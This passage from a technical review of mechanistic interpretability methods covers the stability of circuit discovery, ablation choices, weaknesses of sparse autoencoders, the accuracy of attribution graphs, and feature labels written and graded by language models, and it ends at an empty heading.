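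Changing the settings sometimes changed the circuit almost completely. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the later-year task, the researchers compared seven configurations with the median circuit, which had 28 connections. One configuration took the median of the scores instead of their sum and replaced signals with those from a contrasting prompt instead of an average. Its circuit had 10 connections and shared three with the median circuit, an overlap of 0.086. The low overlap is partly due to size, because a circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.36 with one of 28. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of prompts, so circuit error was no basis for choosing between them.

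Other papers report more stable results. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable across data samples. Their software scores whole components or single neurons rather than connections, which may explain some of the difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) responds directly to Méloux and colleagues. Its method, CEAP, gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG under resampling, with similar faithfulness, so at least some of the instability comes from the estimator. It also reports that differently worded prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so a search that averages over templates could return a mixture that doesn't describe the model's behaviour on any of them.

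### Unstable estimates and multiple answers

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which means that several circuits would satisfy the criteria equally well even with unlimited data. For example, if either of two attention heads can copy the right name, a circuit with one head may work as well as a circuit with the other.

More prompts or better approximations can reduce instability, but neither gives a reason to prefer one of several equally good circuits. High instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters. This could happen because the search switched between a few distinct circuits, or because a few connections were close to the threshold.

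The Jaccard index also counts every connection equally, and the researchers acknowledge that some connections may be stable while the rest change. When they varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%. Every search therefore excluded the same nearly 99% of the connections, which is useful to know even if it remains uncertain which connections should be included.

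Low overlap can also occur when one circuit lies inside another. A circuit of 10 connections entirely inside one of 19 has an overlap index of only 0.53. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found almost this pattern on the indirect-object task. Circuits from different random seeds had a median overlap of 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger one, so the searches differed mainly in where they stopped.

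In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of repeated searches, and stability rose steadily with dataset size. *CIRCUS* (2026) ran a search under 25 configurations and found 625 connections, 2.5% of the candidates, that appeared in every one. Their average influence was about 70 times that of connections found only once. However, the rank correlation between a connection's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29. The configurations also came from one family of settings, so an error common to that family could affect all 25 results.

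### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A stable circuit could still leave out part of what the model does. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking separately at the prompts a model gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. The paper tested a circuit that earlier researchers had built by hand and circuits from three automated methods, replacing the signals from the rest of the model with averages. The circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

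With only two names to choose from, a coin toss would reproduce half the errors. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the correct name when the model did not. A circuit that solved the task perfectly would match all of the model's correct answers and none of its errors. The model errs on fewer than 1% of the prompts, so failing to reproduce those errors barely lowers a circuit's overall agreement with it. The hand-built circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the errors but still agreed with the model on about 98.8% of all 100,000 prompts.

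When the model makes an error, it tends to favor its answer only narrowly, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit could change the result. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer that the model favored by a similar margin. The hand-built circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers, compared with 14.8% of the errors. But on multiple-choice science questions, narrow margins explained much of the gap. For a Llama circuit that kept 2% of the connections, agreement on correct answers dropped from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below its 54.9% agreement on errors. EAP-IG was also an exception on the Python documentation task, where it reproduced slightly more of the errors than of the correct answers.

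A shortage of errors in the search data does not fully explain the problem either. With Gemma, another language model, errors made up 38% of the search data on the harder science questions, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors.

The table shows some of the repairs they tried on the indirect-object task.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
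|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 9.3% | 98.7% |
| ACDC, with half the weight on errors during the search | 37.0% | 91.0% |
| ACDC, searching 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 44.2% | 91.4% |
| Hand-built | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Hand-built, with the output shifted towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| Hand-built, with 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Changing the weights or the search data lost many matching correct answers. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, emphasizing errors as in the second row would gain about 245 matching errors and lose about 7,600 matching correct answers. Replacing the missing signals with values typical of the model's errors also helped, but shifting the output towards the wrong name worked at least as well, so the improvement doesn't identify what caused the errors.

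Each of the 63 additions restores one attention head at one position in the prompt. The researchers used gradients to screen candidates, then tested the promising ones by running the circuit with them. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers than the original. Random additions of comparable structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so adding components alone was not enough.

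Further patching showed that some of the restored heads produced errors by passing on information about the object being handed over, which changed how later heads suppressed the repeated name. When the researchers substituted information from an otherwise identical prompt about a snack, the circuit gave the correct name again on 107 of the 137 prompts. The original circuit could not reproduce this influence. However, the extension comes from one task in one model, and an additional check on 5,200 prompts found that the share of correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points instead of 0.41.

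### The effect of the ablation method

Testing a circuit requires choosing what the components outside it should output. Replacing their normal outputs is called ablation. Zero ablation sets these outputs to zero, which is an arbitrary value for the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Mean ablation uses their average over reference prompts, and resample ablation uses their values from one contrasting prompt. Optimal ablation uses constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's.

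The usual measure of faithfulness compares average margins in favour of the correct answer:

$$F=\frac{\bar m_{\text{circuit}}-\bar m_{\text{empty}}}{\bar m_{\text{model}}-\bar m_{\text{empty}}}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Zhang and colleagues obtained these values on the indirect-object task. Each percentage in brackets is the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced.

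| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.956 (15.2%) | 0.644 (40.6%) | 0.906 (10.0%) |
| ACDC | 1.167 (11.8%) | 0.887 (24.8%) | 0.869 (8.1%) |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 (41.7%) | 0.905 (51.4%) | 0.985 (44.0%) |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 (11.4%) | 1.002 (17.6%) | 0.971 (15.2%) |

Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. Its circuit is furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to 1 under resample ablation, so whether it ranks worst or best of the four depends on the choice of ablation. The comparison under resampling also favours Edge Pruning and EAP-IG, because the researchers had used resample ablation to choose the sizes of those two circuits.

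The hand-built circuit reproduces many more errors under resampling, but this is partly because it becomes less accurate. Its agreement on correct answers falls from 99.5% to 91.2%.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already found that the hand-built circuit's faithfulness score depends on the type of ablation and on whether researchers ablate components or the connections between them. In mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages over a set of reference prompts, the score also rises with the number of prompts. Under one method of ablating connections, the median score was well over 100%, even though that method matched the original researchers' hypothesis most closely.

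Some of these differences come from what each ablation method requires of a circuit rather than from measurement error. Mean ablation removes the details of individual prompts, while resampling can add misleading details. A faithfulness score can therefore be interpreted only together with its ablation method, and a tool that uses the score to choose between circuits may mainly select the one that suits that method.

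### Confidence guarantees for searches

To allow for researchers who check their results repeatedly, Asiaee uses confidence sequences instead of ordinary confidence intervals. If $\theta$ is the true average effect and $C_n$ the interval after $n$ tests, a confidence sequence guarantees

$$P(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n\ge1)\ge1-\delta$$

The researcher can check after every test and stop at any time, and the chance that any of the intervals misses the true value is still at most $\delta$.

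Concentrating on suspicious components creates a different problem, because an average over them no longer describes the original population of tests. Asiaee handles this by mixing the original sampling rule $\Pi$ with an adaptive rule $\tilde q$, and giving each result a weight that undoes the distortion:

$$q=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q,\qquad w=\frac{\Pi}{q}\le\frac1{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose $\Pi$ chooses each of 100 heads with equal probability, and the adaptive rule always chooses one suspicious head. With $\alpha=0.3$, that head receives 30.7% of the tests instead of 1%, and each of its results gets a weight of about 0.03. Every other result gets a weight of about 1.43. These weights let a researcher test the suspicious head often without biasing the overall estimate. In experiments on the digit network, adaptive sampling was better at finding failures than at confirming high fidelity.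 In one case it needed 131 tests to confirm a claim that ordinary sampling confirmed in 64.

Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. He ran the model on contrasting prompts, restored only the circuit's original activations, and measured how much of the normal preference for the correct name returned. Average recovery ranged from 95.9% to 97.2%. Confirming that each circuit recovered at least 90% took between 102 and 118 tests with intervals that adapt to the variance of the results, and almost 2,000 or more with simpler intervals.

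Three heads passed as well as thirteen did, so a certified recovery score does little to determine which heads belong in the circuit. The score is also capped at 1 on each prompt, which hides any overshoot, and it doesn't test whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. Asiaee says that his method solves the problem of estimating a chosen quantity but doesn't establish whether that quantity captures the model's causal structure.

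*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers a guarantee about which components belong to the circuit. It repeats the search on many random subsets of the data, includes a component only if it appears often enough, and abstains on borderline components. Across 100 image classes, circuits from different seeds had an average overlap of 0.973. This deals with the borderline cases that make circuits differ between samples, but the method would still include a component that the base method consistently overrates.

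Sampled tests can also miss rare failures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to prove guarantees for every input and replacement signal within chosen continuous ranges. These guarantees don't extend to prompts or ablations outside those ranges.

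## Tools built on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers consist of the model's own components, but the nodes of an attribution graph are features learned by a sparse autoencoder or a similar network, which researchers train separately on the model's activations. If those features don't correspond to anything the model uses, the graph will be wrong even if researchers measure the links between them exactly.

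### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

The standard training loss compares an activation $a$ with the SAE's reconstruction of it, $\hat a=b+\sum_i s_i d_i$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i s_i\Big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A wrong set of features can have a lower loss than the right one, even when both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

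Suppose a model marks every word that starts with S by adding a unit direction to its activation, and marks the word "short" by also adding a second, perpendicular unit direction. An SAE that has learned exactly these two features reconstructs "short" with strengths of 1 and 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If its second feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature can reconstruct "short" alone, with a strength of 1.41, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. Other words that start with S are unaffected. Training therefore favours the second SAE, whose "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

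Researchers call this feature absorption. It makes a feature an unreliable detector, because the feature looks correct on the texts that activate it but fails to activate on others that an analyst has no reason to inspect. Barez and colleagues describe a check in which the analyst trains a separate classifier for the same concept and looks for inputs where the classifier responds but the feature doesn't. This check only helps with concepts the analyst has already thought of.

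The penalty also biases the strengths downward. If an activation consists of one feature at strength 1 and the SAE gives it strength $s$, the loss is $(1-s)^2+\lambda s$, which is lowest at $s=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the SAE gives 0.9 however much data it trains on. The newer TopK design avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features on each input.

The features also depend on the random seed. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half reappear when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a different seed, although common and clear-cut features tend to be stable. The features also change with the size of the dictionary. A single feature for "bank" in a small SAE may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. Theory gives some reason to expect such ambiguity. Sparse methods provably recover the true directions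 if those directions barely overlap, but the directions in a language model probably overlap a lot. One recent approach fine-tunes the language model together with its SAE to force the directions apart. This makes the features easier to recover, but they then belong to the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### What reconstruction scores miss

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE captures. An SAE can explain a high share and still miss something important. If one direction in the activations has a variance of 100 but no effect on the output, and another has a variance of 1 but determines the answer, an SAE that captures only the first explains 99% of the variance.

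SAEs that reconstruct better can have less reliable features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They varied the number of features in the dictionary and the number allowed to be active at once, $k$. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the reconstruction error of the largest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. But rare features (active on 0.5% to 5% of the data) stayed active on a paraphrase only 50% of the time on average, down from 65%, and dictionary size made almost no difference.

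The losses occurred mainly at the cutoff between the features TopK keeps and those it drops. Active features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. With $k=128$, the last feature kept and the first dropped had nearly equal scores on more than half of the inputs, so a slight change in wording could swap them. Part of the decline may reflect the extra borderline features that a larger $k$ lets in. Some rare features may also track wording rather than meaning, in which case they should change in a paraphrase. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE to keep features above their closest competitors in paraphrases, which raised the survival of rare features by about 9 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

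An analyst who rewords a prompt to check an attribution graph may get different nodes even if the model is doing the same thing, especially if the graph relies on several rare features.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, neither of which anyone knows for a real model.

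When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, fixes the number of active features only on average across a batch of inputs. It found a close match for 3 of the 3,200 features.

In real models, some features are far more common than others. In an experiment that imitated this imbalance, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The sampling rule helps explain how so few features can account for so much of the variance, since the most common 8% produce about 55% of all feature activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features, including those people usually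 hope a large dictionary will reveal.

TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others, but this difference did not show in explained variance. However, the researchers also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. Across those eight runs, SAEs with higher explained variance almost always had features closer to the true ones. So reconstruction may sometimes help to choose between SAEs, but the score alone is weak evidence of how good the features are. At an explained variance of about 0.89, the average similarity between a true feature and its best match ranged from 0.49 to 0.64.

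### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three null baselines in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. In the first, the feature directions were fixed random vectors. In the second, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In the third, the encoder, which determines which inputs activate each feature, was random and fixed.

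The sparse autoencoders were trained on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and had 73,728 features each. To test interpretability, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. Sparse probing tested how well the single most useful feature could identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tested whether swapping features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" could make Gemma place Paris in Japan without changing other facts it gave about Paris.

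With the BatchTopK design, the SAE with nearly fixed directions had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Guessing would score 0.5. The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines in general. The other BatchTopK results are in the table.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
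| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by comparing the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test. The trained SAE scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieved both scores. The SAE with random directions, which did best at probing, was much worse at editing, and the one that did best at editing was weaker at probing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across two designs and three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that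 two SAEs are equally good.

One explanation for the small gaps is that SAEs learn little. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, against 0.86 at the end, while most feature directions had barely moved. The researchers suggest that an SAE may get most of its performance from small adjustments to random directions. They calculate that the nearly fixed directions have essentially no chance of lining up fully with any given feature of the model.

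The baseline can still learn a good deal with nearly fixed directions. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's success at editing may therefore come from what it learned. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and completely frozen directions scored about 0.56.

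The other explanation is that the tests can't detect what SAEs learn. A large set of random directions will probably include one that separates French from English, because the activations already contain that information. A good probing score may then reflect the activations rather than the dictionary. The editing test has a similar weakness. Its score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one of the frozen SAEs explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

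Korznikov and colleagues favour this second explanation and describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. Some designs failed badly on the artificial data, but its features were random and independent, and TopK's advantage there did not carry over to real activations. On the real model, training clearly improved reconstruction, but the other scores can't establish that individual features belong to the model.

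Tests of single features may underrate SAEs if features carry meaning in groups. The researchers also tried probing with the five best features and considered the gaps between trained and frozen SAEs still small, at 3% to 8%. In the BatchTopK example, though, the trained SAE's accuracy was 0.85 and the best frozen one's was 0.80, so the frozen one made about a third more errors. Training seems to improve groups of features more than single ones, which helps little with tools that label or link features one at a time.

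### From learned features to an attribution graph

SAEs describe activations at one place in a model, but an attribution graph shows how features at one layer influence features at a later one. This influence is difficult to trace through MLP layers because they are nonlinear. Many graphs therefore use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but take an MLP layer's input and predict its output as a sum of a few learned features. Cross-layer transcoders let a feature contribute to the output of several later MLP layers.

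To build an attribution graph, a researcher runs the original model on one prompt and records its attention patterns, its normalisation scaling factors, and the difference between each MLP layer's output and its transcoder's prediction. The researcher then builds a replacement model that uses transcoders instead of MLP layers, keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values, and adds each recorded difference back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes.

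With these parts fixed, the links between active features become linear. The effect of feature $i$ on the input of a later target feature $t$ is

$$A_{i\to t}=s_i\,\big(g_t^{\top}d_i\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the MLP output to which feature $i$ contributes. A feature with a strength of 2 that raises the target by 0.5 per unit contributes 1. Error nodes and the model's original inputs also contribute, and all the contributions add up to the target's input, apart from a constant. The researcher repeats the calculation for the most influential features, working backwards towards the prompt.

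The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders get wrong. Even random transcoders would produce this match, so it is no evidence that the transcoders are accurate. A stricter test runs the replacement model without the error nodes. Barez and colleagues report that, in the original circuit-tracing work by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), the replacement model's top prediction then matched that of an 18-layer language model on only about half of the test prompts.

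### What the graph leaves out

An error node has a known effect on later features but no incoming links, so the graph can't show what produced it. Its value also stays constant when a researcher changes an earlier feature, although the real error might change.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves another part of the computation out of the graph. When a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an attention head can attend to the word after the earlier B and copy C. The difficult step is finding that word, but the graph takes its position as given and shows only that information about C reached the output. Fixing the scaling factors causes a similar problem if an edit to the model would have changed them.

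A full graph is also too large to read. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) built graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps and has separate internal streams for text and image. Each graph explains a single feature at one step. The paper limited each graph to 1,000 backward passes and combined the features it had not traced further into additional error nodes. A typical graph for an image feature still had about 10,000 nodes and 1.4 million links. Merging nodes that represented the same feature at different positions left about 900 nodes, and pruning the least influential ones left about 310 nodes and 16,000 links. Merging can hide an effect completely. If a feature contributes 3 at one position and −3 at another, its merged contribution is zero.

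The table shows what made up the target feature's input in the finished graphs, averaged over 51 image features and 35 text features.

| Source of the target's input | Image features | Text features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the graph | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| The model's original inputs | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Small contributions below the cutoff | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Contributions removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

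A reader who follows only the links between image features sees less than half of the explanation. The figures for text look much better, but they are net totals, so positive and negative contributions cancel, and errors of +20% and −17% would appear in the table as 3%.

Pruning accounts for a fairly small part of what is missing, but it is especially likely to remove evidence of mechanisms that work through many weak features, because Mazur and colleagues kept only enough features to cover 80% of the influence in each stream.

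### Checking graphs against the original model

Because the replacement model matches the graph by design, a useful test has to change the original model. Mazur and colleagues took the 30 most influential feature nodes in each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time from the original image generator, and measured how much the inputs to the other 29 changed. They compared these changes with each graph's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.68 in the graphs for image features and 0.55 in those for text features. They cite a correlation of 0.72 from Ameisen and colleagues for a language model, in a similar but not identical test.

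For bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.68 would mean that the graph puts two randomly chosen links in the right order of strength about 75% of the time. A correlation of 0.55 would mean about 69%, and chance would give 50%. Results for individual graphs varied widely, from 0.32 to 0.90. The graphs were better at identifying a few very strong links than at ranking the rest. This shows in the ordinary correlations, which large effects dominate and which averaged 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features. The strongest links in a graph are therefore safer to rely on than its finer structure.

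The text graphs accounted for far more of their targets' input than the image graphs did, but they were worse at predicting the effects of removing features. A graph with small error nodes therefore does not necessarily represent the original model more accurately.

The researchers ran this test before merging positions and pruning, so the correlations don't include any accuracy lost in those steps. They also compared only the sizes of the effects, so the test doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predict if one feature promotes or suppresses another. The 86 targets came from the paper's case studies rather than a random sample.

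One of the case studies tests a suppressing link. In the graph for a cat feature, a text feature that responds to the word "dog" had many negative links. If this text feature suppresses cat features, reversing it should make cats more likely. On prompts for a dog, reversing it alone never produced a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36 images. This supports the link, although the combined edit also used different strengths from the separate edits.

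Another experiment compared the graph with a simpler way to choose features. The generator tends to draw some objects in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, such as a red stop sign instead of a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen either from the graph or by how often they were active at the same time as the red feature. Suppressing the features from the graph gave the requested colour in 82% of images, and suppressing those chosen by co-activation gave it in 77%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using the graph destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images instead of 22%. In this case the graph added some precision, but co-activation achieved much of the same result without tracing any links.

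Broad patterns in attribution graphs may be more reliable than individual links. The share of influence from the text stream fell from 90% at the first of the four steps to 5% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

None of these tests shows that the learned features are the right units. Removing almost any direction from a model's activations has some effect, and a linear approximation may predict that effect fairly well even if the direction means nothing. Comparing these graphs with graphs built from partly random transcoders would help to show whether the learned features are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders but say their method would apply to them. Repeating such a test across random seeds would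 take a lot of computing for cross-layer transcoders. Barez and colleagues report that training one set for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 took about 3,800 hours of computing on high-end H100 graphics processors.

Researchers can also avoid learned features by building graphs from a language model's own MLP neurons, as *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does. This leaves the model's normal computation intact, so there is no reconstruction error. The method still does not account for how the model computes its attention patterns.

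## Labels written and graded by language models

Readers of an attribution graph need labels for its nodes, whether those are learned features or neurons, and there are too many to label by hand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *DECODE* that sparse autoencoders usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features, while studies that inspect features manually typically cover about a hundred. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels, and usually to grade them too.

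### The labelling loop

To label a feature, a program runs the model under study on a large collection of text and picks out passages that activate the feature. Some programs take only the strongest activations, while others sample from weak to strong. A second language model, the writer, receives these passages with the active words marked and writes a short description, such as "places in Texas". A third, the grader, receives the description and unmarked passages and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each word. The score is the correlation between the actual strengths $a_t$ and the predicted strengths $\hat a_t$:

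$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose the feature has strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 8 on the words "flew to Austin Texas". Given the description "places in Texas", the grader might predict 0, 0, 8 and 8, for a score of 0.90. Given "verbs of travel", it might predict 8, 0, 0 and 0, for a score of −0.52.

Two other versions turn grading into classification. In detection, the grader predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activated the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. A third version needs no grader because it compares numerical representations of the meanings of the description and each passage.

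### Why one score is ambiguous

The same detection score can come from a poor description, a poor feature or a careless grader. In one test, half the passages activate the feature and the grader applies every description perfectly. One feature activates on the names of months, but the writer describes it as "summer months", which fits only half of its activating passages. Another activates on the names of months half the time and on unrelated words the rest of the time, and the writer describes it as "names of months". In both cases the grader gets all the non-activating passages and half of the activating ones right, so both features score 75%. A better description would fix the first problem, but only a better autoencoder would fix the second. A careless grader could also produce 75% for a good feature with a good description.

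High scores are ambiguous too, partly because the non-activating passages are usually a random sample, so they are easy to rule out. Suppose a feature activates only on the phrase "pursuant to", and the writer describes it as "legal language". If 4% of the non-activating passages are legal texts, the description still scores 98%.

A faulty feature can also have an accurate description. One of the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. This resembles feature absorption, which makes some features unreliable detectors. Each feature's description fit the passages that activated it. The expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only by comparing the two features, which a program that scores one feature at a time would not do.

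A high score also does not mean that the label describes anything the model learned. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that label scores can be similar for trained language models and models with random weights. This fits the result that autoencoders with nearly frozen directions scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

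The writer and the grader may also share a misunderstanding, especially if they are the same model. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as one of three writers and as the only grader. They argue that classification tasks limit any preference Llama has for its own descriptions, since it never rates them. That removes one kind of favouritism, but a description that only Llama would interpret as intended would still score well.

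Using several graders does not fix a problem in their instructions. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) had a panel of five language models judge whether strengthening a learned feature made a model's writing express a given emotion. When the panel accepted writing that "plausibly evokes" the emotion, features from Llama and Gemma covered nearly the same number of emotions. When the writing had to "primarily express" the emotion, Llama did much better on the same texts. This was because Llama tended to name the emotion, while Gemma conveyed it through scenes and images.

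### Expert judgements and score thresholds

Kim and colleagues built a visual tool, DECODE, to help people tell these kinds of failure apart. They tested it on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 passages, descriptions from three writers, and three scores per description. Three interpretability researchers worked independently for about two hours each. They first compared pairs of similar features to find arbitrary splits, then judged whether the descriptions fitted the remaining features, and then looked for the cause of each failure.

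The researchers assigned a final category to only about a hundred features each. A classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest, with these totals:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Description missed a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
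| Description missed a pattern of context, such as a topic | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| *Features categorised by hand* | *88* | *85* | *106* |

By these counts, 45% to 51% of features were well explained, and 84% to 89% of the failures involved features with no coherent pattern. If that is right, better instructions for the model that writes the labels would fix few of the failures.

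The agreement between the experts' totals is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier's inputs included the label scores, so any errors in the scores could pass into the totals. The tool also automatically rejected descriptions whose average score fell below a cut-off. Experts could move this cut-off, but its default was meant to divide the features roughly in half, and all three experts ended up with a roughly even split. The hand labels give some independent support for the main finding. Excluding arbitrary splits, the experts labelled 81 failures by hand and attributed 61 to features with no coherent pattern. But the tool chose which features to show them, so the sample was not random.

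To test the scores without the experts, Kim and colleagues turned the tool's default cut-offs into automatic rules. They compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, each of which at least one expert had categorised by hand. Of the features with no coherent pattern, the rules correctly identified only 10% and classified 58% as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's labels, identified 67% to 87% of the features with no coherent pattern.

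The experts were also stricter with good features, recognising 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the rules. On a measure that weights all five categories equally, where 1 is perfect, the rules scored 0.36 and the individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41. So the experts' main advantage was catching incoherent features, which matters most to anyone building on the labels.

The default cut-off for a good description was an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stricter cut-off would have rejected more of the incoherent features, but also more of the good ones. The 58% figure therefore shows how badly scoring can fail with a lenient cut-off, but it doesn't limit how well scoring can work with a different one.

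The reference set also has weaknesses. One of the paper's authors and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled it separately, and the author then read the model's reasons and made the final decisions. The author did not see the experts' labels, but the reference still depends on one person's reading of the categories, helped by the same kind of system that was being tested. The percentages also may not hold for the whole autoencoder, because the tool had favoured ambiguous features.

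Most of the experts' errors came from the classifier that extended their judgements to features they hadn't labelled by hand. On the same five-category measure, the experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling all three experts' labels raised the overall score to 0.62, mainly because one expert's hand labels replaced the guesses the classifier had made for another expert.

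Labels can also influence the people who check them. One expert read the phrases the three writers shared before looking at the passages. For one feature, the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description, but reversed the decision after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed two other decisions in a similar way. The two experts who looked at the passages first didn't reverse any decisions in this way.

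### When the reference label is wrong

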